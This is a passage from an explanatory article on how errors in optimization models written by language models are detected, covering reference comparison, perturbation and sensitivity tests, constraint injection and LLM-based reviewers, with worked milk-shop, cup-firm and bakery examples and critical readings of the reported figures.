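EquivaMap accepts all four faithful models, but it also accepts one of the two unfaithful models, which would leave the shop short if the price rose. SOVER rejects both unfaithful models but also one faithful model. For a company about to act on the result, a false rejection is usually the less serious mistake, because someone can check the counterexample and see that it is harmless.

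SOVER's guarantee applies to models of a fixed size. It can cover every price at once by treating the price as an unknown, but it has to fix the number of products or cities first. Its searches may also take too long on industrial models with thousands of integer variables. FLARE, a system by Robbins and colleagues, removes the size restriction by seeking a proof that holds for all possible data. An AI agent writes both models in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, then tries to prove that every permitted plan in one model has a counterpart in the other and that the objectives rank these counterparts in the same order.

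With Claude Opus 5 as the agent, FLARE judged all 54 hard pairs correctly, at an average of about seven minutes and $1.18 per pair. It also found nine faulty proposals in earlier work by other researchers: five of EvoCut's cutting planes and four reformulations that were wrong or relied on unstated assumptions. A failed proof attempt is inconclusive because the agent may have missed a proof. A successful one is reliable only if the translation into Lean is correct, since an error there could lead the agent to prove a statement about a different model. Robbins and colleagues had a doctoral student check the Lean versions of all 109 models in their test set, and the student found no errors.

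### Scoring each component

All these methods return a verdict on the whole model. Refai and Ahmed instead score its parts, which shows how close a failed attempt came and what went wrong. They match the generated constraints with those in the reference and calculate two shares:

```
precision = matched constraints / all generated constraints
recall    = matched constraints / all reference constraints
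```

In the earlier aircraft-assignment example, the language model found two of the four reference constraints, so recall was 50%. It also added an unnecessary non-negativity constraint, so two of its three constraints were in the reference and precision was 67%. Variables are also scored on recall and precision.

The scores count every constraint equally, whether or not it matters. On a packing problem, Llama 3.1 added non-negativity constraints to variables already restricted to 0 or 1. These constraints were redundant, but they lowered precision to 66%. On a diet problem, GPT-5 produced only 40% of the reference constraints with one prompt and still reached the optimal value. The low recall was a useful warning, because the missing constraints might bind with other data. A recall score alone cannot distinguish a harmless difference from one that could matter, and it also depends on whether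 the reference states a rule as one constraint or two.

A perfect score for constraints is not sufficient either. With two of the prompts for an aircraft-landing problem, DeepSeek Math had 100% precision and recall for constraints, but its optimal values were off by 75% and 92%. Its recall for variables was only 25%, which the constraint scores alone would not show.

Refai and Ahmed therefore also evaluate matched constraints at 100 random points and measure the typical difference between the generated and reference versions. This can catch a wrong coefficient in a constraint that otherwise looks right. It also penalizes harmless rescaling, so the two forms of the cup firm's limit on hours would give very different numbers. Refai and Ahmed call this measure the most reliable predictor of how far the optimal value is from the correct one, with a correlation of 0.92. That figure depends almost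 entirely on one output from Llama 3.1, whose optimal value was off by a factor of about 160. Without that output, the correlation across the published results is about 0.18. With four problems and three language models, the study is too small to establish which score predicts a correct answer.

### What a reference model cannot provide

Like matching a known optimal value, comparing formulas with a reference is mainly useful on test problems, because a company with a new problem normally has no reference model. It is also useful in practice when a company wants a faster version of a model it already trusts, since the trusted model can serve as the reference. SOVER and FLARE suit this task well. For a new problem, a check has to work from the description and the generated model alone.

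Even when a reference model exists, it is one person's reading of the text. If the expert who wrote the cup firm's reference assumed that the number of cases must be a whole number, SOVER would correctly report that a model with continuous variables differs from it, but that difference would not make the model wrong.

Unstated assumptions also affect whether two models are equivalent. The two ways of writing the milk shop's demand have the same best plan only if milk has a positive price, which few people would think to mention. Robbins and colleagues tested how much such assumptions matter by asking language models to judge the 54 pairs without a proof. When the prompt listed every assumption, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 96.3% of the time. When it had to supply reasonable assumptions itself, its accuracy fell to 75.9%, mostly because it rejected valid models. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell from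 100% to 93.2%.

Even a rigorous comparison can miss an error in the reference model. If the milk shop's reference lacked the expiry rule, FLARE could validly prove it equivalent to a generated model with the same omission.

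## Perturbation tests that need no reference

A company without a known optimal value or a reference model can still run a perturbation test, which means changing a number in the data, solving again and checking whether the result responds as the description implies. For example, if the milk shop's supplier cuts its weekly limit to almost nothing, the cost should rise or the plan should become impossible. If the result stays the same, the generated model may not contain the limit.

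### How ReLoop tests a model

Lian and colleagues built such tests into ReLoop. They start once a program has run and returned an optimal value, z*:

1. The language model that wrote the program reads the description again. It lists up to ten constraints and up to ten cost or revenue terms that the model should contain, and names the number that governs each.
2. ReLoop multiplies one of these numbers by an extreme factor. The factor is 0.001 for a capacity or a cost, 100 for a demand or a revenue, and 0.01 for anything else.
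3. ReLoop runs the program with the changed number and records the new optimal value, z′. If the code contains the number itself instead of reading it from separate data, ReLoop edits the code.
4. It calculates the relative change:

```
r = |z′ − z*| / |z*|
```

If r is below 5%, ReLoop warns that the constraint or term is probably missing and requests a repair. If r is between 5% and 30%, ReLoop treats the result as uncertain and takes no action. If r is above 30%, it treats the constraint or term as present. It does the same if changing a constraint's number makes the model infeasible, since the constraint evidently had an effect.

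This test can find errors that a comparison of optimal values misses. For example, the milk model without purchase limits returns the correct cost of 620. When ReLoop's factor cuts the week 1 limit from 120 units to 0.12, the faithful model becomes infeasible, but the faulty one still returns 620, so it gets a warning.

The expiry rule is a less clear-cut case. It uses a shelf life of one week, which ReLoop's factor of 0.01 would shorten to under two hours. Lengthening it to two weeks is more informative. In a faithful program that reads the shelf life from the data, the optimum then falls from 620 to 500, a change of 19%. The program without an expiry rule never uses the shelf life, so its optimum stays at 500. By ReLoop's thresholds, the 19% change is uncertain and the lack of change produces a warning.

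At a week 2 price of 2.5, storing milk doesn't pay, so both programs return 370 whether the shelf life is one week or two, and the same thresholds produce a warning for both. An unchanged total therefore doesn't prove that the model omits something. The faithful model includes a storage cost of 1 per unit, but even at the original prices the shop stores nothing, so cutting that cost to 0.001 leaves the total at 620. ReLoop would report that the storage cost is probably missing.

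Conversely, a component can respond strongly and still be wrong. A milk model that swaps the prices of the two weeks reacts to both prices by 40% or more, so it passes both tests. Lian and colleagues list coefficients of the wrong size among the errors their method cannot address. They also point out that the same language model writes the program and lists what to test. If it misses a rule both times, ReLoop never tests for that rule.

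The researchers measured accuracy after repair but did not measure how accurate the warnings were. On the 203 MAMO problems, adding the perturbation tests and the repairs they trigger raised Claude Opus 4.6's share of correct answers from 75.4% to 79.8%. Eleven answers became correct and two correct ones became wrong. On RetailOpt-190, Claude's share stayed at 31.1% by the strict score. The researchers say this is because faulty retail models usually have a wrong overall structure that still reacts plausibly when the data change, whereas the MAMO errors are more often a single missing constraint or cost.

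Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, report less favorable results from an outside evaluation of ReLoop's tests. They applied the tests to 18,204 outputs from six sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, and the perturbation tests reached a verdict on only 803. They also used a logic solver to compare each program with the formulas written alongside it. In 1,905 outputs, the program and formulas provably described different problems. The perturbation tests flagged 324 of these, cleared 51 and gave no verdict on the rest. They also flagged 369 outputs whose formulas and code provably agreed. At most 428 of the matching outputs received a verdict, so the tests flagged at least 86% of those they judged, compared with 86% of the mismatched outputs they judged. A warning was therefore almost no evidence of whether the code matched the formulas. Some of the 369 warnings may still have been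 justified, because formulas and code can agree with each other and both omit a rule in the text.

### Tests that a faithful model cannot fail

In July 2026, Li and Hai proposed replacing the thresholds with theorems. Each number in a problem description has a role. It may be a capacity, a requirement, a cost, a reward, a share of a total, or the amount of something that one unit uses. Sensitivity analysis, the study of how an optimum changes with the data, establishes how the optimum must respond to a change in a number if the model uses the numbers in these roles. If a generated model's optimum responds differently, the model does not use the numbers as described. Such a test is *sound*, meaning that it never flags a faithful model as long as the test's stated assumptions hold, but a model that passes may still be wrong.

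The *direction* test raises or lowers one number and checks which way the minimum cost moves. Raising a purchase limit from 120 to 130 enlarges the feasible set, so it cannot increase the minimum cost. Raising a demand cannot reduce the cost, and neither can raising a price if quantities cannot be negative. One of the faulty milk models requires purchases of *at least* 120 units a week. When that number rises to 130, the model's cost rises from 840 to 910, which proves that the model doesn't treat the number as an upper limit. A model whose cost doesn't change still passes, because a correct constraint may be slack.

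The *curvature* test compares the best results at three equally spaced values of a capacity or requirement. The cup firm can earn $2,000 with 1,200 pounds of resin, $2,400 with 1,440 pounds and $2,550 with 1,680 pounds. The first extra 240 pounds add $400 and the next 240 add only $150. In a linear program, each equal addition of a resource never adds more profit than the one before. This follows from duality, a theorem that expresses the best profit as the lowest of several straight-line functions of the amount of resource. If a later addition does add more, the number must appear somewhere in the program other than as a limit.

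The test requires all three versions to have an optimum. It also ignores whole-number requirements, because they can break the corresponding rule for costs even in a correct model. For example, if a truck carries 10 tons and each trip costs 500, moving 10, 15 and 20 tons costs 500, 1,000 and 1,000, so the first extra five tons cost 500 and the next five cost nothing.

The *crush* test sets a capacity to zero, or a requirement to a huge number, which should make the model infeasible. With a week 1 purchase limit of zero, the milk shop cannot meet that week's demand for 60 units. If a model still returns a cost of 620, it lacks the limit. The test is valid only if the change really makes the problem impossible. Li and Hai check this by solving a complete formulation that someone has declared correct, so the test needs a reference model after all.

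The *prohibitive-cost* test makes one activity so expensive that no sensible plan would include it. If some feasible plan does without the activity, the result must equal the result of forbidding it. For the shop that sells long-life milk, the correct optimum is 500, but a generated model that leaves out the storage cost gives 440. Raising the storage cost to a million leaves that result unchanged, while forbidding storage raises it to 620, and the difference reveals the missing term.

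Setting a profit to zero does not give an equivalent test, because a firm may keep making printers that earn nothing if each one lets it sell ink. In maximization problems, Li and Hai instead raise the amount of a limited resource that one unit of the product uses. Their program tries two very large numbers, such as a million and a billion, because the size needed is not known in advance. They also constructed correct models with costs of ten billion or more that fail the test, and found that these models pass when the test numbers are larger.

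The *zero-requirement* test sets every requirement to zero and checks that the minimum cost is also zero. It applies when no cost is negative, there is no fixed charge, and the constraints allow doing nothing. Suppose a milk program has the week 2 demand hard-coded as 100 instead of reading it from the data. When both demands in the data are set to zero, the program still buys 100 units and reports a cost of 500.

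The *exchange* test swaps all the numbers of two products that play the same part in every constraint. The cup firm's best profit doesn't depend on which product is listed first, so it stays at $2,625. Suppose the program multiplies the first product's profit by ten, perhaps because of a units error. With the original numbers, it recommends 90 cases of mugs and reports $22,500. After the swap, the factor of ten applies to champagne glasses, and the program reports $24,000. Tests that change one number at a time generally miss this error, because a profit ten times too high still rises or falls when it should.

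Other checks need no roles. For instance, multiplying the objective by three must triple the optimal value, and deleting a constraint cannot make it worse. A wrong formulation also satisfies these rules, so the checks only reveal programs that misreport what the solver found.

### Why no fixed threshold is enough

Suppose a business must make one unit at a cost of 1, and has capacity for 1,000. ReLoop's factor reduces the capacity to one unit, which is still enough, so the optimum stays at 1 and r is zero. The test therefore flags this correct model at any threshold above zero, and at a threshold of zero it flags nothing, because r cannot be negative. Li and Hai use a family of models like this one to prove that no threshold makes the test both sound and useful. Tuning the threshold doesn't help because the false alarms come from changes of exactly zero. That may also be why Lian and colleagues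 found that their accuracy varied by less than 1% for lower thresholds between 1% and 10%.

Cutting the capacity to zero would solve the problem in this example, but not in general. Li and Hai describe a bakery chain that can operate up to three depots, one of which is Aston. The cheapest plan costs $2,760 a week and leaves Aston closed, so reducing Aston's capacity, even to zero, has no effect on the cost. When they ran their own version of ReLoop's detector on a faithful model of this problem, it gave four warnings, the first about Aston's capacity. The crush test avoids this mistake because it only runs if its precondition holds, and the precondition fails here because the chain can supply all its stores without Aston.

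A threshold measures how much the result moved. To interpret that, the user has to know whether the result should have moved, which depends on the rest of the problem.

### What the tests cannot detect

Some changes to a model affect none of these tests. One harmless example is multiplying the whole objective by a positive constant.

A more serious limit is that these tests can't detect an unnecessary constraint that doesn't bind for any of the test data, because the model then gives the same results as the faithful model. The error may matter later, with data outside the range the tests covered. Setting capacities to zero and costs to a million widens that range but does not remove the limit.

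Usually, only the exchange test can detect a single number with the wrong scale, such as the inflated profit on mugs. The test requires a second product with the same role, which many problems don't have.

The tests also depend on numbers that appear in the text, so they can miss the omission of a rule that has no number of its own. In the bakery problem, a depot can ship only if the chain pays to operate it. Li and Hai deleted this rule for the Brook depot from a correct model. The reported cost fell from $2,760 to $2,150, a difference equal to the $610 cost of operating Brook, and none of the tests flagged the model. The tests could also miss the omission of the spoilage rule in the milk problem if the description said only that milk spoils before the next delivery, without giving a shelf life.

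When the tests detect an error, they can identify the specific numbers that are wrong. In another version of the bakery model, the researchers swapped Brook's capacity of 190 crates with one store's requirement of 110. The tests identified both misplaced numbers, because increasing the capacity made the model infeasible and increasing the requirement made the plan cheaper.

### How many known errors the tests detect

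To measure this, Li and Hai used their 326 faithful NL4Opt models and 6,947 mutants, which are copies with one known error each. They took the role of every number from the experts' formulations and checked preconditions against those formulations.

Their tests flagged none of the 326 faithful models, while their version of ReLoop's detector flagged 54.9% of them. One unresponsive number is enough to flag a model, and word problems often contain a limit that doesn't bind. The comparison excludes ReLoop's repair loop, which discards some of the changes that a false warning leads to. In one respect the comparison favored ReLoop, because the detector received the exact location of every number.

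The zero follows from the theorems, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software implements them correctly. The experiment also assumes a perfect reading of the text, because the roles came from the same formulations that the tests examined.

The tests detected 56.1% of 3,361 mutants across five core types of error: a reversed inequality, a missing constraint, swapped limits, a missing objective term, and maximizing instead of minimizing. The table gives the rates for all eleven types. Its middle column shows the results when the tests have no reference model for checking their preconditions.

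| Change to a faithful model | Li and Hai, with reference | Li and Hai, without reference | ReLoop's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Maximizing instead of minimizing, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
| Inequality reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Constant in place of a limit | 60.8% | 37.5% | 91.3% |
| Term missing from the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
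| Constraint missing | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Limits of different constraints swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| Constant in place of a coefficient | 38.8% | 38.8% | 94.8% |
| One number used at ten times its size | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| Number attached to the wrong product or activity | 27.1% | 26.8% | 78.5% |
| Objective doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Redundant constraint added | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

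ReLoop's detector has the higher rate for most types of error, but it also flags 54.9% of correct models (first row), and its other rates are meaningful only in comparison with that one. It flags 56.4% of the models that maximize when they should minimize, which is hardly more. For missing constraints, the type of error it was designed to find, the difference is 32 percentage points.

Li and Hai's tests miss many errors because the tests' preconditions don't hold. For missing constraints, the crush test applied to 270 of the 846 mutants and detected all 270. Across the five error types that depend most on preconditions, the tests detected 70.0% of mutants where the precondition held and 23.5% where it did not. The tests also detected 40.4% of the 1,321 mutants that kept the correct optimal value. Comparison with an answer key could not have found any of these. Checking a model took only about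 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds.

### What is lost without a reference model

A company with a new problem has no reference, so the middle column applies to it. Over all 6,947 mutants, detection falls from 44.5% with a reference to 29.2% without one. Excluding the 652 harmless changes (doubled objectives and redundant constraints) raises these rates to about 49% and 32%. For the five core types, detection falls more steeply, from 56.1% to about 29%. A third of the errors still detected are models that optimize in the wrong direction, which can be found just by comparing the model's objective with the word "minimize" or "maximize" in the text.

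Without a reference, detection of missing constraints drops from 42.9% to zero. With a reference, the crush test can establish that the milk problem is impossible when the purchase limit is zero, and then show that the generated model is still feasible. Without one, the test can check whether the problem is impossible only by using the generated model's own formulas. If those formulas omit the limit, they imply that the problem is still possible, which matches the model's feasible result, so the test misses the error. Li and Hai leave the crush test out when there is no reference because it would compare a solver run with itself.

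The direction test cannot replace it. A user who knows from the text that 120 is a purchase limit can raise and lower it, but the result doesn't change if the model omits the limit, or if the model is faithful and the limit is slack. ReLoop's detector treats an unchanged result as a sign of error, so it finds many omissions but also flags many correct models. A sound test would need more information about the rest of the problem before concluding that the model is wrong.

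Some omissions can be found without solving the model. Li and Hai also designed a format for generated models in which every coefficient and limit must refer to a number listed from the text, and their software rejects a model that leaves a listed quantity unused. If the limit of 120 appears nowhere in a milk model, this check should find the omission, which the solver tests cannot do. The zero in the table applies only to those solver tests. The check won't help if the model uses the number in the wrong place, the rule has no number, or the list is incomplete.

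### When the mistake is in the reading of the text

Outside a controlled experiment, someone also has to assign a role to every number. Li and Hai had a language model do this, then ran the tests on optimization models that Qwen2.5-7B had generated for NL4Opt problems. The tests flagged 416 of 1,474 usable outputs. Of these, 155 had the correct optimal value, and the researchers reviewed all 155 against the problem text. A language model made the first assessment, and people checked the uncertain cases, the apparent violations and a sample of the rest.

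| Finding | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The flag identified a real error in the model | 5 | 3.2% |
| The flag came from a misread role, but the model had another error | 31 | 20.0% |
| The flag came from a misread role, and the model was faithful | 119 | 76.8% |

In 150 of the 155 cases, then, the test had responded to the language model's misreading of the text. The most common mistake was to label the amount that one unit uses as a capacity or a requirement. If the language model labels the 20 pounds of resin per case of mugs as a capacity, then under the direction test a higher number should help the firm. Raising it lowers the profit instead, so the test flags a correct optimization model. In other cases the language model treated a cost as part of the objective when it belonged to a budget limit, or used product names that were more detailed than the optimization model's variables.

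The theorems still hold in these cases, but they guarantee only that the model and the assigned roles are inconsistent. They don't show which is wrong. If the answer key is right about the outputs it marks as having the wrong value, though, about 71% of the 416 flags were on faulty models, counting the 36 in the first two rows.

To reduce the false alarms, Li and Hai limited the direction and curvature tests to numbers that the generated model uses in a position that fits their assigned role. If the text analysis labels the 20 pounds a capacity but the model uses it as a coefficient, the tests skip that number. Li and Hai also changed how the exchange test pairs products. The number of flagged outputs with the correct value fell from 155 to 13, but the share of wrong-valued outputs that the tests flagged also fell, from 27.6% to 15.9%. Because only 13 outputs with the correct value were still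 flagged, at least 23 of the 36 faulty models in that group lost their flag.

A stronger language model makes fewer errors for the tests to find. When DeepSeek V4 Flash generated the optimization models, the stricter version of the tests flagged 17 outputs on the complex MAMO problems, all of which had the wrong value. On the NL4Opt problems, where nearly every output was correct, the version with the added condition flagged only one.

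### Testing the response to prices

*OptiLoop* (Xu, Wang and Dinh, 2026) adapts the approach to companies that have to agree on a shared plan without revealing their costs to each other. A coordinator sends each participant a price for every item in the plan. Each participant's program returns that participant's preferred quantities, and the coordinator adjusts the prices until the quantities agree. A language model writes the program for a new participant, and OptiLoop tests it in short trial runs against an established, trusted one.

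One test raises the price that the participant receives for an item and checks that it does not offer less. Like the direction test, this rests on a rule that holds for any correct program. Suppose only one price changes, from p to p′, and the quantity of that item changes from x to x′. Let F be all the participant's other costs in each plan. Because each plan is the best one at its own price:

```
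F − p·x     ≤  F′ − p·x′
F′ − p′·x′  ≤  F − p′·x
```

Adding the two lines gives (p′ − p)(x′ − x) ≥ 0, so price and quantity cannot move in opposite directions. OptiLoop samples four quantities and reports a failure if most of them move the wrong way.

It combines such tests with inspections of the code. One inspection looks for costs that appear in the data but nowhere in the program, much like the check for unused numbers. Another looks for a cost that the program applies to fixed data instead of a decision. For example, a milk program might charge the week 2 price on the 100 units that customers want instead of the units the shop buys. It reports the correct cost of 620 and passes ReLoop's test because the total changes with the price. But extra milk in week 2 is free in this model, so the solver may choose a plan that wastes milk.

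Xu and colleagues tested the system on 40 supply-chain scenarios and counted a program as correct if its objective value was within 0.1% of a hand-coded version's. With only basic checks that the program runs and solves, 66.0% were correct. The trial runs, code inspections and resulting repairs raised this to 80.0%, and adding lessons stored from earlier problems raised it to 93.0%. These figures combine detection with repair, so they don't show how often the tests raised false alarms.

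Another experiment covered the 13 scenarios in which the basic checks had not led to a correct program. Code inspection alone led to a correct program in four, trial runs alone in five, and the two together in eight. Some of the remaining failures involved costs that rise in steps, such as overtime pay. A program can respond correctly at the quantities in the trial runs but wrongly at quantities the runs don't reach.

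### Testing with plans that should fail

The tests so far check what the solver chooses after a change in the data. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces constraint injection, which instead fixes the plan and tests whether the generated constraints allow it. The method was developed for vehicle routing, where trucks leave a depot, visit customers and return. It removes the objective and forces the program to use a particular set of routes. If the program rejects a plan known to be feasible, it contains a constraint that doesn't belong there, and if it accepts a plan that breaks exactly one rule, that rule is missing.

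One common omission is the rule that every route must start and end at the depot. Without it, the solver may send a truck around a loop of customers that never touches the depot. In some problems the best plan contains no such loop, so the faulty program still returns the correct optimal value. Constraint injection forces a loop through customers 3, 4 and 5, and the faulty program accepts it.

To test a capacity constraint, the method has to set a limit that rules out the altered plan but not the original. In one example, two trucks carry loads of 14.5 and 16.1, and moving a customer from one route to the other changes the loads to 18.0 and 12.6. Luo and colleagues set the capacity to 17.48, so only the original plan fits. This avoids the false alarms that slack constraints cause in ReLoop, because the correct response is known for both plans. The check can still miss a wrong capacity in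 the program, since any value from 16.1 to just below 18.0 gives the same two responses. It also misses errors in the objective, so the researchers combine it with a comparison of optimal values.

The same idea works for the milk shop. The plan that buys 120 units in week 1, stores 60 and buys 40 in week 2 breaks only the expiry rule, so it is infeasible in the faithful model and feasible in the model without the rule. This holds even at a week 2 price of 2.5, where lengthening the shelf life had no effect on either model. Prices don't affect the check because it doesn't use the objective.

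The plans can be hard to obtain. Luo and colleagues derive them from programs that experts wrote for 18 kinds of routing problem, and use the check mainly to select training examples and to score a language model's attempts during training. A company with a new problem has no such programs, but it may be able to write down a few forbidden plans by hand. The milk shop's manager doesn't need to know any optimization to say that milk bought in week 1 cannot be sold in week 2, and one plan that breaks this rule is enough to reveal that the model lacks it.

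## Review by language models and the tests they write

A language model can compare the problem description with the generated optimization model, so it can find a missing rule that the solver cannot detect. Solver tests are weakest at finding such omissions. Li and Hai's tests, for example, did not detect the omission of the rule that a depot must be open before it can ship, which has no number of its own. A language model that reads "milk spoils before the next delivery" and finds no limit on storage can report the omission, whatever the prices are.

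A reviewer can also add requirements that the problem description omits because they seem obvious. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of canals that should carry as much water as possible from reservoir 0 to reservoir 8. A language model wrote an optimization model that limited the flow in each canal but left out the rule that a reservoir along the way can pass on only the water it receives. Suppose the only route is a canal that can carry 10 units followed by one that can carry 4. The faulty optimization model maximizes the water leaving reservoir 0, so its maximum is 10, although only 4 units can reach reservoir 8.

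The main objection is that the reviewer may misread the text in the same way as the author. If the author understood that milk spoils but forgot the constraint, a second look can find the mistake. But suppose the description says only that the shop "sells milk from that week's delivery". A language model that treats this as background information will leave out the expiry rule, and will probably miss the omission when it reviews its own work.

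### Comparing the model with a restatement of the text

Opt-Verifier divides writing and review among several agents:

1. One agent summarizes the description as a *structure*, which names the standard problem it resembles, the variant, and the constraints, including unstated ones.
2. A second agent writes the optimization model from the description and the structure.
3. A third agent translates the finished model back into a structure, and a fourth compares it with the original one.
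4. After the solver has run, two more agents put the solution into words and look for contradictions, such as a reservoir that sends out more water than it receives.
5. A final agent revises the model in response to the comments.

In the canal example, GPT-4o-mini omitted the flow rule when it wrote the model directly but included it when asked to formulate the standard maximum-flow problem. Self-review can correct this kind of mistake because the language model is already able to supply the missing rule.

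The comparison in step 3 is less useful for catching misreadings. If the first agent leaves the expiry rule out of the structure, the second will probably leave it out of the model, and the two structures will match. Step 4 offers another chance to catch the omission, because the evaluating agent considers the solution in light of the original problem.

With GPT-4o-mini in every role, Opt-Verifier matched the stored value on 66.7% of the complex MAMO problems and 45.0% of the IndustryOR problems. Without the comparison of structures, these figures were 55.2% and 29.0%; without the review of the solution, they were 53.1% and 41.0%. Among errors that language models had actually made, the comparison of structures found 67% of constraint errors and 83% of variable errors, while the review of the solution found 79% and 95%. The review did worst on wrong parameters, finding 72%.

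Liu and colleagues also tested the checks on 30 correct models and 270 altered ones, and reported precision (the share of flags that are justified) of 83% to 93%. A reviewer that rejected every model would have had a similar precision, 90%, because nine in ten of the models were wrong. The comparison of structures used a correct structure as its standard, so this experiment could not reveal a shared misreading.

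*TriVAL* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a review of how the system interprets the problem description. Before writing any formulas, the system lists the facts in the description, the ambiguities that could affect the model, and the interpretation it adopts for each ambiguity. One ambiguity might be whether a quantity must be a whole number. A reviewing agent checks this list against the description. Later reviews check the formulas against the list and the description, and the code against the formulas. Each stage allows up to five rounds of review and revision.

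The researchers tested TriVAL on NL4COP, their collection of 150 combinatorial problems such as routing and scheduling. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as both author and reviewer, the best of five runs solved 69.3% of the problems without any reviews and 87.3% with all three. Constraint errors fell from 30 to 12 and variable errors from 12 to 6. A language model can therefore find some of its own mistakes, contrary to the strongest version of the objection. Some of the gain may come from extra computation alone, since the reviews raised average token use from 41,600 to 62,800 per problem.

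Reviewing DeepSeek's reading of the problems helped least. Removing that review lowered scores by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points, while removing the review of the formulas lowered them by 11.3 to 14.0. Perhaps DeepSeek seldom misread these problems, or the reviewer shared its misreadings. The scores fit either explanation. Fang and colleagues warn that such reviewers may still miss subtle constraint violations and ambiguous formulations.

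### Specialists and the option to report nothing

The detector in *OptArgus* reviews finished work but does not repair it. It looks for 83 types of error, too many for one reviewer to check well in a single pass, so an agent called the conductor reads the description, formulas and code and decides which of four specialists to call: objective, variable, constraint or implementation. For example, it calls the objective specialist if the description specifies a maximum but the formulas minimize.

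Each specialist returns a short list of suspected errors, each with its type, the supporting evidence and a score for how strong that evidence is. When one finding depends on another, such as a cost term that uses a doubtful variable, the conductor consults a second specialist. The system then merges duplicates, removes findings that follow from a more basic error, and ranks the rest. If no findings remain, it reports nothing.

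Language models tend to find faults when asked to, so this last option is important. The prompts even tell the specialists to stay silent if they conclude in their own explanation that the code needs no correction.

The researchers compared the detector with a single reviewer that had the same material, list of errors and option to report nothing. Both systems used DeepSeek-V3.2 for every role.

| Test | Single reviewer | OptArgus |
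|---|---|---|
| 484 correct outputs: no error reported | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| 1,266 outputs with one inserted error: correct family ranked first | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| The same outputs: exact type ranked first | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| 6,292 outputs from 13 language models: F1 | 0.521 | 0.617 |

OptArgus improves most on false alarms. It flagged about one in seven correct outputs, while the single reviewer flagged more than half. Naming the exact type is a strict standard, and a user who sees the right family and the evidence may not need the exact type.

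F1 combines precision with recall, which is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. Of the 6,292 outputs, 2,084 were faulty. A reviewer that flagged every output would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.331 and an F1 of 0.498, so the single reviewer's 0.521 is hardly better than flagging everything. OptArgus does better but is still far from reliable. If its precision and recall were both 0.617, for example, it would miss about 800 faulty outputs and raise about 800 false alarms.

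OptArgus also had the higher F1 when Qwen3-Max-Preview replaced DeepSeek in both systems. This advantage may not hold on harder problems, since only 10 of the 484 underlying problems come from IndustryOR and 36 from the complex part of MAMO. The scores are also little evidence of how well a model reviews its own work, because DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote only one in thirteen of the natural outputs.

### What the judges get wrong

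Li and Hai compared language-model judges with solver-based tests on 60 faithful models and 132 mutants, twelve for each of their eleven types of change. Each judge received the problem and the formulas and returned "correct" or "incorrect".

| Method | Mutants flagged | Faithful models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Hai's solver tests | 47.7% | 0.0% |
| ReLoop's detector, as reimplemented by Li and Hai | 78.8% | 56.7% |
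| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, one answer | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, majority of five answers | 93.2% | 11.7% |

The small Qwen judge finds most of the errors but also flags more than half of the correct optimization models as wrong. DeepSeek V4 Flash does much better, and taking the majority of five answers removes some of its false alarms. The main objection to this kind of review is that the judge may misread the problem in the same way as the model's author. These rates don't test that, because a program inserted the errors into correct models.

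The panel also includes 24 harmless mutants, which have doubled objectives or redundant constraints. The published counts imply that the five-answer judge flagged 105 of the 108 harmful mutants and 18 of the 24 harmless ones. If those 18 and the 7 faithful models it flagged all count as false alarms, the judge wrongly rejected 25 of 84 acceptable models, or 30%.

In most of the wrong accusations, a judge rejected a faithful model with continuous variables for lacking an integer requirement, although the experts' formulation had none either. Some of these accusations, like the dispute over whether the cup firm can sell part of a case, depend on convention. But the wrong accusations were as confident as the correct verdicts, so a user could not tell them apart by confidence.

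Li and Hai propose starting with the flags from the solver tests, because each one proves that the model conflicts with the roles assigned to the numbers. The judge's opinions come second, as advice for someone to check. Of the 108 harmful mutants, both methods flagged 62, the judge alone flagged 43 and the solver tests alone flagged one. The solver tests thus add almost nothing to the number of errors found, but they separate 63 proven errors from 43 suspected ones. All the false accusations were among the flags raised only by the judge.

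That separation relies on roles taken from the experts' formulations. If a language model misreads a role, a false accusation can end up in the first group too.

The researchers also had DeepSeek V4 Flash judge 5,769 outputs that Qwen2.5-7B had generated. It flagged 96.5% of those with a wrong value and 35.6% of those with the correct one. Some of the flags on outputs with the correct value were probably justified, since a matching value can hide an error. Of all its flags, 84.0% fell on outputs with a wrong value, partly because about two-thirds of the outputs had one. If the generating model got 90% of the values right and the flagging rates stayed the same, only about 23% of the flags would fall on outputs with a wrong value.

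### Tests that language models write

A language model can write tests for a computer to run, rather than give an opinion. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi, 2025) presents a system from IBM that does this with four agents.

The example is a plant that makes gearbox housings and mounting brackets. Each unit needs an hour of inspection, and eight hours are available. A housing also takes two machine-hours and a bracket takes one, with ten available. Each housing earns $120 and each bracket $90. The best plan is two housings and six brackets, which earns $780.

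The first agent writes an interface that specifies what a solution must contain in the problem's terms, which here are the numbers of housings and brackets. The tests can run on any model that returns these numbers, however it defines its variables. The second agent writes the tests from the description and the interface, without seeing a model. The third writes an auxiliary model, and the system runs the tests on it. If the model fails, either the model or the tests could be wrong, so the agents rewrite both, up to a maximum number of rounds.

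The fourth agent checks whether the tests are strict enough by changing one constraint to create a mutant. If it lowers the inspection limit from eight hours to seven, the best plan becomes three housings and four brackets, for $720. This mutant would pass a test that only checks whether the plan fits within the available hours, but a test that requires a result of $780 would reject it, or "kill" it in software testing terms.

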